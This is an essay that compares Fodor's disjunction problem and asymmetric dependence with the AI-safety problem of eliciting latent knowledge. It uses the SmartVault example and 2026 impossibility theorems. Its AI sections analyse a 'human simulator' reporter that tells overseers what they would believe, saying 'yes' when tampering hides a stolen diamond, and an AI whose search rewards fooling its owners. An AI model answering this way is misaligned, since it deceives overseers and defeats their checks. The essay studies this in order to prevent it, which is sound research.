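# The disjunction problem, asymmetric dependence and the search for an honest AI reporter

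## What are the disjunction problem and the honest-reporter problem?

The disjunction problem is a problem in the philosophy of mind for theories that say a mental symbol means whatever causes it. Horses cause the symbol "horse", but so do cows on dark nights. The symbol would then seem to mean *horse or cow on a dark night*, and applying it to a cow on a dark night would be correct. Such a theory has to explain why the symbol means only *horse*, so that applying it to the cow is a mistake. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made the problem well known in the 1980s and later proposed a solution called asymmetric dependence, which holds that cows on dark nights would not cause "horse" unless horses did, but horses would cause "horse" even if cows did not.

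The honest-reporter problem comes from AI safety research. Developers want an AI system to report what it has worked out, and they can train it on questions whose answers people can check. But a system that reports what it has worked out may give the same answers to all of those questions as a system that reports what a person would conclude from the same evidence. In that case, the training data does not favour the honest system. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, described this problem in 2021 and called it "eliciting latent knowledge". In both the disjunction problem and the honest-reporter problem, two accounts of what a signal is about fit every ordinary case and differ only over a deceptive one.

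### Causal theories of content

The *content* of a mental state is what the state represents. For example, the content of the belief that it is raining is that it is raining. Causal theories try to explain how a physical state, such as the firing of a group of neurons, comes to have content.

An older idea was that a representation resembles what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the modern causal alternative to Dennis Stampe's 1977 paper, and illustrates his point with a photograph of one of two identical twins. The picture resembles Judy and Trudy equally, but it is a photograph of Judy because she stood in front of the camera, and it remains one even if it came out badly. Causation also runs in one direction, as representation does, while resemblance runs in both.

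Stampe's other example was a tree stump, whose rings represent the age of the tree because the passing seasons produced them. Smoke means fire in a similar way. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and it leaves no room for falsehood, because if the smoke in a forest means fire, there is a fire. But a person can think that there is a fire when there is none. Causal theorists start from natural meaning, so they have to explain how thoughts can be false.

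Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) replaced bare causation with information. As Robert Cummins summarises the idea in his chapter on Dretske, a state carries the information that *p* if the probability of *p*, given that state, is 1. Fodor preferred laws that connect properties, so what matters is whether horses as a kind cause "horse", not which animal caused which thought.

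All these theorists accept a restriction that Fodor (1984) states in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*: the condition under which R represents S must not include words about meaning or about what someone has in mind. If such words were allowed, the task would be trivial, since one could say that "horse" means horse because thinkers use it to refer to horses. The restriction leaves the theorist with only causes, laws and probabilities.

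### How error becomes a puzzle

A *tokening* of a symbol is one occurrence of it, such as one thought of "horse". According to the simplest causal theory, which Fodor himself called "crude", symbols express the property "whose instantiations reliably cause their tokenings" (Fodor 1987, quoted in Uslu 2024, *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*). Uslu illustrates the theory's problem with an example he credits to Fodor (1990), about horses and cows on dark nights.

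Suppose a walker sees a cow across a field at night and thinks "horse". Anyone would call this a mistake, and for it to be a mistake the symbol "horse" must mean *horse*. On the crude theory, however, a symbol means whatever causes it. Since both horses and cows on dark nights cause "horse", the theory implies that the symbol means *horse or cow on a dark night*, and that the walker was right.

Fodor's argument of 1984 is more general. Let S be the situation that a symbol R is supposed to represent, and T another situation that also causes R. R correlates better with "S or T" than with S alone, so if representation is a matter of correlation, R represents "S or T". For example, suppose horses cause 95 of a person's 100 tokenings of "horse" and cows on dark nights cause the other 5. The probability of a horse given "horse" is then 0.95, while the probability of a horse or a cow on a dark night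 is 1. By Dretske's standard, the symbol carries the information that a horse or a cow on a dark night is present, but not the information that a horse is present. A theory that identifies a symbol's meaning with whatever it correlates with best therefore counts the causes that were supposed to be errors as part of that meaning.

Cummins argues that the cow can't be ruled out as an unreliable cause of "horse", because a full enough description of the circumstances will always make it reliable. That cow, at that distance and in that light, would produce "horse" again. People also make some mistakes systematically. For someone who regularly mistakes shrews for mice, shrews reliably cause "mouse". On the crude theory, he writes, misrepresentation is "always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content".

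Dretske tried to solve the problem by separating learning from what comes afterwards. During the learning period, a teacher makes sure that the signals are strong and clear, so that only horses prompt "horse". Those lessons fix the meaning, and a cow that prompts the symbol later prompts it falsely. Fodor objected that no principled line divides the lessons from the rest of life, and that the proposal doesn't cover symbols that nobody learned. His main objection was that a cow on a dark night would have caused "horse" during the lessons too, had one turned up, since by hypothesis it does so afterwards. Once such counterfactual cases count, the lessons tied the symbol to horses *and* to cows on dark nights, so its meaning is still disjunctive. Dretske could add that the teacher would have corrected the pupil. But then the meaning depends on the teacher's intention to reward "horse" only for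 horses, and the theory is not allowed to assume things like intentions.

Stampe appealed instead to normal conditions. A tree adds one ring a year in normal weather, so on his account rings caused by drought or burrowing insects misrepresent the tree's age. Fodor asked why we should treat the seasons as what the rings represent and the absence of insects as a background condition. A thermometer represents the temperature of the air because somebody made it to measure that. A coin in a person's pocket also expands and contracts with the temperature of both the air and the body, but nothing about the coin determines which of the two it represents. Even if rings represent age when conditions are normal, it does not follow that rings left by insects misrepresent the tree's age, since they might represent what the insects did. In Fodor's view, the appeal to normal conditions works only for things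 that have a purpose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed way to separate the causes that fix a symbol's content from those that do not. It also lists causes quite unlike cows in poor light, including drugs, electrodes in the brain and spoken questions. A person who hears "What kind of animal is Fido?" may think "dog" with no dog in the room and without being mistaken. That seems to be why the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* warn against simply equating the disjunction problem with the problem of false belief. The causes that matter for the comparison with AI are those that produce error because they look like what the symbol represents.

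### The SmartVault and its two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, present the AI problem through an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The building has a camera, other sensors and many moving parts that can stop a thief if operated in the right combination. The combinations are too complicated for the owner, so an AI operates the parts.

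The central part of this AI is the *predictor*, which takes in what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the vault might perform, then forecasts what the camera will show next. A search procedure checks many possible sequences and picks one whose forecast video looks good by human standards. The owner only needs to judge the video and does not have to understand the actions.

Some sequence of actions might lose the diamond but leave the camera showing one, and the video would look as good as the video of a safe diamond. One commenter on ARC's announcement of the work makes the same point, that the camera image leaves out most of what is going on, so a person cannot tell a good state from a bad state that looks good. Extra cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a sufficiently elaborate plan might defeat every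 camera, and partly because they would rather not have a powerful system searching for ways to fool its owners.

They would prefer to ask the predictor. If it correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show, its calculations must account for the doctoring somewhere, and in that sense the predictor "knows" about it (the quotation marks are theirs). Their question is also an ordinary one. Cotra points out in the discussion of the announcement that even if a thief used technology that no human could follow, people would still understand that the diamond was no longer in the room.

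To get the answer, the developers add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human language. They train it on cases that people can judge with confidence. A weak AI runs the vault while humans watch the video, follow the AI's actions and label each case with the right answer to questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The developers hope that a reporter that learns to answer easy questions will also answer hard ones truthfully.

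Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. For simplicity, they assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network in which arrows show which variables depend on which others and probabilities specify how strongly.

- The *direct translator* puts the predictor's own view of the facts into human terms. The predictor might, for instance, have a separate variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the whereabouts of the diamond, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". The direct translator looks up where the predictor places the diamond and converts the coordinates into one of the human values.
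- The *human simulator* takes over much less. It passes on only the opening video, the actions and the forecast video, and then works out what a human who had seen these would believe. Whatever else the predictor has inferred about the room, this reporter leaves unused.

The direct translator thus gives the answer that the human *should* give, while the human simulator gives the answer that the human *would* give. On the training cases these answers are the same, so neither reporter makes errors and the data do not determine which one the training produces. This is *reporter non-identifiability*. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the honest direct translator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

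None of this shows that training will produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible on the face of it that direct translation is the most natural thing for a reporter to learn. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so a realistic possibility of failure is enough for them to reject this one. If training did produce the human simulator, the owner would again have a search procedure that favours any tampering good enough to deceive a person.

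### A model with three facts

The whole difference between the reporters fits into a small model with three statements, each of them simply true or false.

- **D**: the diamond is in the vault.
- **T**: undetectable tampering has occurred.
- **V**: the video shows a diamond.

Here "shows a diamond" means that a careful viewer who also knows the actions would take the video to show a real diamond in the room. The model assumes that such a video has only two possible sources, a diamond that is there and tampering that nobody can detect:

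V holds exactly when D or T holds.

When asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator answers "yes" exactly when D holds, and the human simulator answers "yes" exactly when V holds. This simplification replaces the probabilities of the Bayes nets with truth values, and a long chain of human inference with the single statement V, but it keeps the feature that causes the problem.

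| Situation | D | T | V | Direct translator | Human simulator | Occurs in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, no undetectable tampering | true | false | true | yes | yes | yes |
| Diamond gone, no undetectable tampering | false | false | false | no | no | yes |
| Diamond safe, undetectable tampering | true | true | true | yes | yes | no |
| Diamond gone, undetectable tampering | false | true | true | **no** | **yes** | no |

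T is false throughout training because humans can confidently label only what they can make out. When T is false, "D or T" is true exactly when D is true, so V and D always agree and the reporters give the same answers. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the reporters. Their answers differ only when V is true and D is false, which happens only in the bottom row. An example of undetectable tampering that left the diamond in place would not help either, because both reporters would answer "yes".

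Christiano and colleagues allow the weak AI to tamper with the sensors during training, as long as the tampering is extremely obvious to the people watching. For example, it might remove the diamond and tape a photograph of it crookedly over the lens. The labellers see the tape and write "no". The direct translator answers "no" because the diamond has gone, and the human simulator answers "no" because a human would not be fooled. In the model this scene belongs in the second row, where T is false. A reporter can therefore be trained on any number of crude tricks, get every one of them right, and still be the human simulator.

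### How the two puzzles line up

The mapping between the two puzzles is an inference from their set-ups, not a result in either literature. The diamond corresponds to the horse, and the answer "yes" corresponds to the symbol "horse". The cow on a dark night corresponds to the tampered scene in the bottom row, where the diamond is gone but the video still shows one. Each deceives by producing the same appearance as the real thing, a horse-like shape in one case and a picture of a diamond in the other. The learning period, in which the pupil meets only horses, corresponds to training, in which T is always false.

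Fodor considered a reply on Dretske's behalf, that a teacher who knew the animal was a cow would have corrected the pupil. This reply is weaker in the vault case, because a human labeller who watched an undetectably doctored video would have written "yes" and so rewarded the wrong answer.

Like "horse", "yes" has two candidate meanings. It might mean that the diamond is in the vault (D), or it might mean that the diamond is in the vault or that undetectable tampering has occurred (D or T). Under the crude causal theory, the human simulator's "yes" means D or T, because diamonds and undetectable tampering both cause it. The answer would then be true in the bottom row, where the diamond is gone and the owner reads "yes" on the screen. To call it false, one has to show that it means D even though tampering also causes it. Fodor's condition, if it works, does the same for "horse".

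## How does Fodor's asymmetric-dependence condition work?

Fodor's answer to the disjunction problem rests on a one-way dependence. Lancaster University's course notes, *Fodor*, illustrate this kind of relation with naming and paging. Nobody can page a person who has no name, but people can have names without anyone ever paging them, so paging depends on naming and not the reverse. Fodor thinks a symbol's mistaken uses depend on its correct ones in the same way.

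### The three clauses

In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a symbol "X" means X if three things are true:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything else, Y, also causes "X"s, then the law that Ys cause "X"s depends on the law that Xs cause "X"s, and the dependence does not run the other way.
3. The dependence holds at a single time and is not a matter of which law came first.

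All theories of this family require a law. Paul Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, calls this requirement the basic formula on which later refinements build. By itself, the requirement leads back to the disjunction problem, because there is also a law that cows on dark nights cause "horse". The dependence clause has to distinguish that law from the law about horses.

Fodor's laws are looser than those of physics. Hilary Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, compares them to a geologist's claim that, other things being equal, rocks of one stratum lie below rocks of another. Such a law has exceptions but still supports conclusions about what would happen in unobserved cases. Putnam suggests that the law that horses cause "horse" means only that horses frequently make passers-by think of horses, or that they do so more often than any other single kind of thing.

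These laws connect properties, whereas Stampe's theory, according to the encyclopedia's notes, relates one individual to another. The dependence clause needs general laws. When a particular cow makes a walker think "horse" one night, no horse is involved, and the cow would have had the same effect if every horse in the county had been in a stable. But the general fact that cows on dark nights affect this walker in this way may depend on horses.

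A single animal also has many properties, and only some of them explain its effects. A brown horse is a brown thing, but other brown things do not make people think "horse", so there is no law about brown things that the theory must account for. Fodor therefore limits the dependence clause to Ys that cause the symbol "qua Ys", meaning because they are Ys. *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* calls this assumption about which properties do the causing crucial to the theory, alongside asymmetric dependence, and finds a difficulty in it as well.

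### Breaking a law

To test for dependence, one supposes that a law no longer holds and works out which other laws would survive. This is *breaking a law*. For "horse", the condition comes down to two claims about what would happen:

- If horses did not cause "horse", cows on dark nights would not cause it either.
- If cows on dark nights did not cause "horse", horses still would.

Philosophers usually assess such claims by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. The less a world differs from ours, the nearer it is. "If A had been so, B would have been so" is true if B holds in the nearest worlds where A holds.

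Fodor spelled out the comparison in reply to an objection by the philosopher Ned Block, which Mariano recounts in *Double Disjunctivitis*. Block pointed out that the letters c-o-w might have been a word for trees. In a world where they are, trees cause "cow" and cows do not. So other things can cause "cow" even when cows don't. Fodor replied that the test applies only when all else is equal. Block's world requires two separate changes from ours, that cows don't cause "cow" and that trees do. A world with only the first change is nearer to ours.

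Applied to "horse", the two claims together put the worlds in a definite order.

| World | Do horses cause "horse"? | Do cows on dark nights cause "horse"? | Distance from the actual world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | yes | yes | none |
| Only the cow law fails | yes | no | nearest |
| Both laws fail | no | no | farther |
| Only the horse law fails | no | yes | farthest |

If the worlds come in this order, the nearest world without the horse law also lacks the cow law, and the nearest world without the cow law still has the horse law. An opponent has to show that the order is wrong.

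### The condition applied to "horse"

Suppose first that horses no longer cause "horse" in the walker. The cow in the field had its effect because it looked like a horse and things that look like horses made the walker think "horse". Once horses themselves have no such effect, looking like one is no help to the cow, and the cow law fails too. (Critics ask whether this reasoning already assumes that "horse" means *horse*, which would make the theory circular.)

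Suppose instead that cows on dark nights no longer cause "horse", perhaps because someone has put lamps in the field or the walker has better night vision. Horses would still cause "horse". The cow law therefore depends on the horse law but not the other way round, so "horse" means *horse* and the walker made a mistake.

The same test covers causes that involve no mistake, such as spoken questions. According to the encyclopedia, a question can prompt the thought "horse" only because horses can prompt it.

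The disjunction problem also concerns a rival law, that *horses or cows on dark nights* cause "horse". The argument here adapts the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's parallel case of dogs and foxes. If horses did not cause "horse", cows on dark nights would not either, and the rival law would fail. But if only horses caused "horse", the rival law would fail while the horse law still held. The rival law therefore depends on the horse law, and not the other way round. So "horse" does not mean *horse or cow on a dark night*, because that would require the horse law to depend on the rival law.

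The argument works only if the rival law says that horses and cows on dark nights *both* cause "horse". That law fails as soon as the cows stop causing the symbol, as in the second row of the table, where horses still cause it. If the rival law said only that *at least one* of the two causes "horse", it would fail only when both stopped. Breaking it would then break the horse law as well, so each law would depend on the other. According to the encyclopedia's notes, the matter is less simple than the derivation suggests, and Fodor's solutions of 1987 and 1990 differ from it and from each other. In 1990 he compared the two simple laws directly. He wrote that "cow" means *cow* and not *cow or cat* because cats cause "cow" only if cows do, while cows cause it whether or not cats do.

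Fodor also applied the test to causes that form a chain. Fire causes smoke, and smoke causes the word "smoke", so fire causes the word too. If fires stopped producing smoke, people would still say "smoke" when they saw it. But if smoke stopped prompting the word, fires would no longer prompt it. The word therefore means *smoke* and not *fire*. In this example the condition favours the nearer cause, which is awkward for the word "horse", because the way a horse looks is a nearer cause of the word than the horse itself.

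### The dog that salivates at a bell

Asymmetric dependence also occurs where nothing has the kind of meaning Fodor wants to explain. In Pavlov's experiments, food made a dog salivate, and after training a bell did too. The bell had this effect only because food did, whereas food would have had it without the bell. The salivation might be a natural sign that food is present, as smoke is of fire, but it is not a thought about food, and it is not false when the bell rings and no food comes.

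The clause about time deals with this kind of case, which Fodor discussed in *Psychosemantics* (1987). The dog's response to the bell depends on food historically, because the training needed food to work. But the clause requires a dependence that holds now, so if the food law failed at a given moment, the bell law would have to fail at the same moment. A trained dog that suddenly lost its response to food would presumably go on salivating at the bell, at least for a while, so the bell law does not depend on the food law in the required sense.

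On Fodor's view, how a person acquired a symbol does not settle what it means. Suppose someone learned to apply "horse" to horses only by looking at cows. Their response to horses would then have come from seeing cows, but nobody would want to say that the symbol means *cow*.

Here Fodor departs from Dretske, who relied on a learning period to fix the meaning. For a trained reporter, the dependence clause of Fodor's condition would concern how the reporter's answers now depend on the diamond and on tampering. The training labels would matter only through the dependencies they produced.

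### From *Psychosemantics* to *The Elm and the Expert*

Fodor published the first version of the theory in *Psychosemantics* and revised it in the title essay of *A Theory of Content* (1990). The essay starts with a rough statement about cows and cats and later gives a fuller list of conditions, which Mariano sets out. The list requires a law and an asymmetric dependence that holds at a time. It also requires that Xs actually cause some tokenings of "X" and that other things actually cause some too.

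Fodor requires that a symbol also have other causes, even though those causes created the disjunction problem, because he requires what he calls *robustness*. A symbol is robust if it keeps its meaning whatever causes its tokenings. People think "horse" because they see a cow in the dark, read a western or remember a childhood holiday, and they mean *horse* every time. Fodor held that "asymmetric dependence engenders content only if it produces robustness".

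Without the requirement, the theory would count too many things as meaningful. If only fire caused smoke, smoke would satisfy the dependence clause automatically, because there would be no other causes to compare with fire. Smoke would then mean *fire* in the same sense in which "horse" means *horse*, and no smoke could be false. The requirement excludes smoke in this imagined case because smoke has no other causes.

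In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor was less concerned with the clauses than with how the theory fitted the rest of his view of the mind. He took psychology to be about computation, and he wanted to combine that view with a theory of content such as the one in his 1990 essay. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook, 1997) reads the book as an attempt to reconcile the idea that thinking is computation with the idea that content is information, a relation between brain and world. Computations operate on symbols inside the head, so it is not obvious that they would stay matched to contents that depend on things outside it.

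In the fuller 1990 version, Fodor claimed only that the condition is *sufficient*. A symbol that meets it means X, but a symbol might also mean X without meeting it. Some well-known counterexamples therefore don't refute him, because they challenge a different claim, that *every* meaningful word meets the condition. Putnam imagines that English has a word "superbillionaire" for anyone worth at least a hundred billion dollars. Half a dozen such people exist, but they hide their wealth, and neither they nor the people close to them use the word. Possibly no superbillionaire has ever caused anyone to say it, although it plainly refers to them. "Witch" presents a similar problem, because there are no witches to cause anyone to say it.

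Putnam anticipates the reply that the theory was never meant for words that have definitions, such as "superbillionaire". He objects that we would have to interpret a language before we could tell which of its words have definitions, whereas Fodor wanted to explain a word's reference without interpreting the rest of the language. This objection counts against Fodor's larger aim more than against the condition itself.

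Fodor offers the condition only as sufficient for meaning. If the reporter's "yes" met it with respect to the diamond, "yes" would mean that the diamond is in the vault, but a "yes" that failed it might still mean that for some other reason.

### Doubts about the asymmetry

The order of worlds in the table would be wrong if breaking the cow law also broke the horse law, or if breaking the horse law left the cow law intact.

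Putnam raises the first possibility with pictures of cats. Perhaps these would stop causing "cat" only if most people had no idea what cats look like. But then cats would not cause "cat" either, and the dependence would run both ways. He suggests that Fodor could avoid this by reading the law as saying that cats *sometimes* cause "cat". Even if ordinary people could not recognise a cat, some biologists could, so the law about cats would still hold. The sight of an apple might sometimes make someone say "cat" too, but Putnam expects Fodor to answer that this is an accident and not a law.

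Putnam's example of people who pretend to be soldiers is harder to answer. Both soldiers and impostors cause uses of "soldier", and Fodor needs soldiers to still cause them if impostors did not. Putnam thinks that if impostors did not cause them, the most likely reason would be that the word meant something else, in which case soldiers would not cause them either. Fodor could suppose instead that people had become able to spot every impostor, but Putnam thinks a world where people had such an extraordinary ability is very far from ours. The cow example was easier because a lamp in the field was enough to break one law and leave the other intact. A better imitation takes a larger change to separate it from the real thing, and the extreme case is two kinds that nobody can tell apart.

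In *Robustness without asymmetry*, Manfredi and Summerfield (1992) argue that a symbol can have many causes and still have one meaning (robustness) without the other causes depending on the proper one (asymmetric dependence). They conclude that Fodor fails to give conditions that are both sufficient and free of semantic terms. They also deny that there is a single disjunction problem, because explaining error and explaining robustness are different tasks. A philosopher who expects one solution to cover the whole cluster of problems may overlook a good solution to part of it.

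Electrodes are a simple example of a cause that seems not to depend on the proper one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa (1994), who point out that carefully placed electrodes could produce almost any brain event, including whichever one is "horse", whether or not horses caused it. Mariano describes a person who remembers a tree with the letters c-o-w carved in its bark, and for whom trees now bring those letters to mind. This example is weaker because it depends on the visible shape of a written word, while Fodor's theory applies in the first instance to symbols in the brain.

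The best reply to such cases is that the condition is meant only to be sufficient. If "horse" means *horse* although electrodes can cause it independently, then "horse" has its meaning in some way that the condition does not describe. To refute the claim of sufficiency, a critic needs a symbol that meets every clause and means something else. But if electrodes can produce every symbol in the brain, this reply severely limits what the condition can explain, because few or no actual thoughts satisfy it.

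*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that Fodor cannot consider only hypothetical cases in which his conditions hold. His theory is about the laws that govern an individual thinker's symbols, so we have to check whether those laws depend on one another in actual thinkers as the theory says.

According to the paper, breaking the law that connects horses to "horse" generally does not break the other laws. Each law works through a mechanism, a series of steps from the thing in the world to the symbol. Part of the mechanism that connects horses to "horse" plays no role in connecting anything else to it. Without that part, horses would no longer cause "horse", but other things still could. For example, suppose that every horse came to look like a camel. Someone who saw one would no longer think "horse", but a cow seen dimly would still prompt the thought. This is the bottom row of the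 table, the world that Fodor needs to be farthest from the actual one.

Fodor comes closest to an answer in his reply to Block, where he says that only the nearest worlds count. A defender could add that a world in which one walker's brain responds differently is nearer to ours than a world in which every horse looks like a camel. If so, we should break the horse law by changing the walker and leaving the horses alone, and the cow law might then fail too. But this defence needs a way to measure the distance between worlds that does not already assume what "horse" means. Requiring all else to be equal does not provide one, because each world meets that requirement apart from a single change, and the dispute is about which change to make.

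## Are the two problems the same problem?

The two problems overlap, but the honest-reporter problem involves two gaps, and part of it is missing from Fodor's. The *learning gap* is between the training data and the reporter, because the data do not determine how the reporter will answer in situations that training left out. The *content gap* is between the reporter's answers and what they mean. Someone might know every possible situation in which the reporter says "yes" and still not know whether "yes" is about the diamond or about how the scene looks.

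Reporter non-identifiability is the learning gap. The disjunction problem is the content gap, because philosophers who argue over "horse" already know that horses cause uses of the word, as do cows on dark nights, but disagree about what this implies for its meaning.

### What the training data leave open

In the model with D and T, training covers only the two situations without undetectable tampering. In those two, a reporter that fits the data must answer "yes" when the diamond is there and "no" when it is gone. In the two situations with tampering, it can give either answer, so four reporters fit the data perfectly.

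| Reporter | Says "yes" exactly when | Diamond safe, undetectable tampering | Diamond gone, undetectable tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | D holds | yes | no |
| Human simulator | D or T holds | yes | yes |
| Tampering alarm | D holds and T does not | no | no |
| Reverser | D or T holds, but not both | no | yes |

The tampering alarm reports a loss whenever there is undetectable tampering, and the reverser gets every tampered scene wrong. The number of possible reporters doubles with each kind of scene that training leaves out, so ten kinds would allow 1,024 reporters.

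Christiano and colleagues concentrate on the direct translator and the human simulator, both of which follow procedures that are easy to describe. They write that it is not obvious whether gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting a network) would find the translator or the simulator. According to *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, the outcome would depend on "inscrutable AI reasons" or something like a coin flip.

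More evidence could close the learning gap. One correctly labelled scene in which the diamond is gone and nobody can detect the tampering would rule out the human simulator and the reverser. A correctly labelled scene in which the diamond is safe despite such tampering would rule out the alarm. But people cannot label these scenes, because they cannot detect the tampering.

### What remains once the answers are known

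Suppose engineers examine a reporter's internals and establish that it says "yes" exactly when D or T holds. They have found a human simulator, and the learning gap has closed. The reporter then says "yes" when the diamond is gone and the camera shows a fake. Is this a false report about the diamond or a true report about appearances?

The engineers' findings do not answer this question. If a reporter says "yes" exactly when the scene would convince a person, its "yes" could mean that the diamond is there, in which case undetectable tampering always fools it, or that the scene would convince a person, in which case it never makes a mistake. Both descriptions fit the same answers, so further observations of when the reporter says "yes" cannot show which is correct.

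In *Thoughts Without Masters*, Greenberg (2000) asks what makes a thought have one content and not another, which he calls "the content question". He treats the disjunction problem as one version of it. Another version comes from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. Kripke imagined a person who has only ever added small numbers, and asked what makes it true that this person means addition by "plus", rather than a function that matches addition for those numbers but gives 5 for all larger sums.

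Kripke's example starts like the learning gap, with a finite record that fits two functions, but he then allows an observer to know everything about the person, including how they would answer sums they have never met. He argues that the observer still could not say what the person means by "plus", because people make mistakes in long sums and a list of their likely answers does not show which are mistakes. The engineers are in the same position with their human simulator.

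Some writing on AI has come close to describing the content gap. *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction* argues that reporters will by default learn whatever interpretation of the predictor's network makes the teacher's answers true, whether or not those answers match reality. Answers can easily be true in this sense. If "the diamond is on the pedestal" refers to the part of the network that tracks the camera image, then a person who says so after looking at a doctored image gives a true answer. The post claims that the problem would remain even with a guarantee against human simulators. If so, a reporter could translate faithfully and still be talking about the wrong thing.

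### The fox before graduation

Dretske's learning period is the closest historical counterpart to reporter training. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Fodor's objection, a pupil learns "dog" from dogs alone, then calls a fox "dog" immediately after the learning period ends. The fox would have triggered "dog" just before the period ended too, so perhaps the pupil learned "dog or fox" and has made no mistake.

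Fodor argued in general terms that even perfect teaching would not fix a single meaning. He supposed that, during the lessons, the right situation always produced the symbol and nothing else did. Better labels would therefore not answer the objection, just as perfect labels do not distinguish the two reporters in the vault example.

Dretske could hardly reply that only the situations that actually arose should count, because his own theory also counts situations that didn't. Fodor cites Dretske's example of a planet that has both water and XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and behaves just like water. A person there learns the concept "water" from samples of XYZ alone. According to Dretske, that person's belief that something is water is the belief that it is either H₂O or XYZ. H₂O was not among the samples, but it is part of the belief's content because it would have produced the same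 response.

Undetectable tampering corresponds to the fox, and the end of training corresponds to graduation. Developers who say "we trained it on real diamonds, so 'yes' means that there is a diamond" are making Dretske's argument. Fodor's objection applies if their reporter is a human simulator, because it would already have answered "yes" to the tampered scene on the last day of training.

The objection assumes that the pupil would say "dog" on seeing a fox. Fodor was entitled to assume this because Dretske was trying to explain error, which requires that something other than the symbol's proper cause can trigger it after the lessons. But a pupil who could tell foxes from dogs would not call a fox "dog" during the lessons or after them, so the argument would not apply. Developers do not know whether training produces a reporter like that pupil. Although Fodor's argument is about learning,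 it addresses the content gap.

Timing also matters, because a half-trained reporter might answer a tampered scene quite differently from the finished one, and its answer would then reveal little about what the finished one had learned. The encyclopedia's version avoids this problem by introducing the fox just before graduation. By then the pupil is almost the same as the graduate, and the first response to the fox comes before any correction could change it.

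*Naturalizing Semantics*, a study of both philosophers, also concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't make room for misrepresentation, and that Fodor's own theory has trouble with error too.

### The impossibility theorems of 2026

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the learning gap as a mathematical result. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets with extra kinds of node. Circles represent facts about the world, squares the AI's decisions, and diamonds the objective that training rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what information the AI has when it decides. An arrow into the objective shows what the score depends on.

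In their first example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then answers questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects the measurements, so the AI can make a guess about it. There is no arrow from sunshine to the objective, because the developers cannot score an answer against a fact they never observe. Such a fact is *latent* for them, as the diamond's true position is latent for an owner whose camera somebody has tampered with.

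The paper distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable. A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99% success rate is honest but not truthful when they are wrong. For a sufficiently capable AI whose observations settle the question, the honest answer is the true one. Developers might therefore hope to produce honesty by rewarding true answers.

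In practice, developers can reward an AI only for answers that somebody judges to be true. Friedl and colleagues add an *evaluator*, a person or mechanism that gives a verdict on each question. The AI scores 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. An AI that always gives the evaluator's verdict is an *evaluation simulator*. The human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is human.

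They prove (Theorem 5.1) that if the evaluator makes mistakes in the training labels that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that gets the best possible score is an evaluation simulator. Suppose the training data includes a few scenes with undetectable tampering, which people label "yes". A reporter that can recognise such scenes from the predictor's state loses a point each time it honestly answers "no". Random slips do not have this effect. If a labeller presses the wrong key once in fifty scenes, the right answer is still the most likely label for any given scene. Christiano and colleagues had already observed that human mistakes favour the human simulator, and the theorem narrows this to mistakes the AI can learn to predict.

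Theorem 5.2 applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares an objective that rewards the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator.

1. While the evaluator is always right, the two objectives reward the same answers.
2. In some situation outside training the evaluator is wrong, and there the objectives reward different answers.
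3. Consider an AI that agrees with the evaluator everywhere. It gets a perfect score in training on both objectives, but it gives a dishonest answer in the situation where the evaluator is wrong.
4. If training is *indifferent* between AIs with perfect scores, it may produce this one.

In the vault, the evaluator's verdict is V and the truth is D. V and D agree whenever T is false, so the proof needs only the bottom row of the four-case table from the first section.

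The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. If the method might produce any AI with a perfect score, and the evaluation simulator has a perfect score, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem does not give the probability of the bad outcome. A method that produced an honest reporter 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with it, because the theorem rules out only certainty.

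The paper's abstract puts the result more strongly. It says that no training strategy based on feedback and "only on agent behaviour" can be certain to produce an honest agent. But feedback on behaviour does not by itself make a method indifferent, because gradient descent may tend towards one of two reporters that behave alike. Developers who understood this tendency would have a method that was not indifferent in the paper's sense. The authors' own example of such a method keeps training until the AI reaches a certain level of capability. That would exclude weak reporters, but it would not separate two that both have perfect scores. (Whether other methods could favour honesty is a separate question.)

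Friedl and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They consider only questions about the values of variables and offer no solution. Theorem 5.1 also relies on conditions from earlier work, including one that the AI's answer affects nothing except its score. This condition fits a reporter in training better than one in use, whose answers help determine what the vault does next.

The two further assumptions that matter most for the comparison with Fodor are that the developers and the AI share the same set of variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. By definition, then, an answer to a question about the diamond is about the diamond, and the evaluation simulator's "yes" in the bottom row is false. These assumptions close the content gap before the proofs begin. The paper acknowledges that something is missing here, since it raises the question of what it would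 mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model of the world. Its appendix mentions several philosophical accounts of belief but does not rely on any of them.

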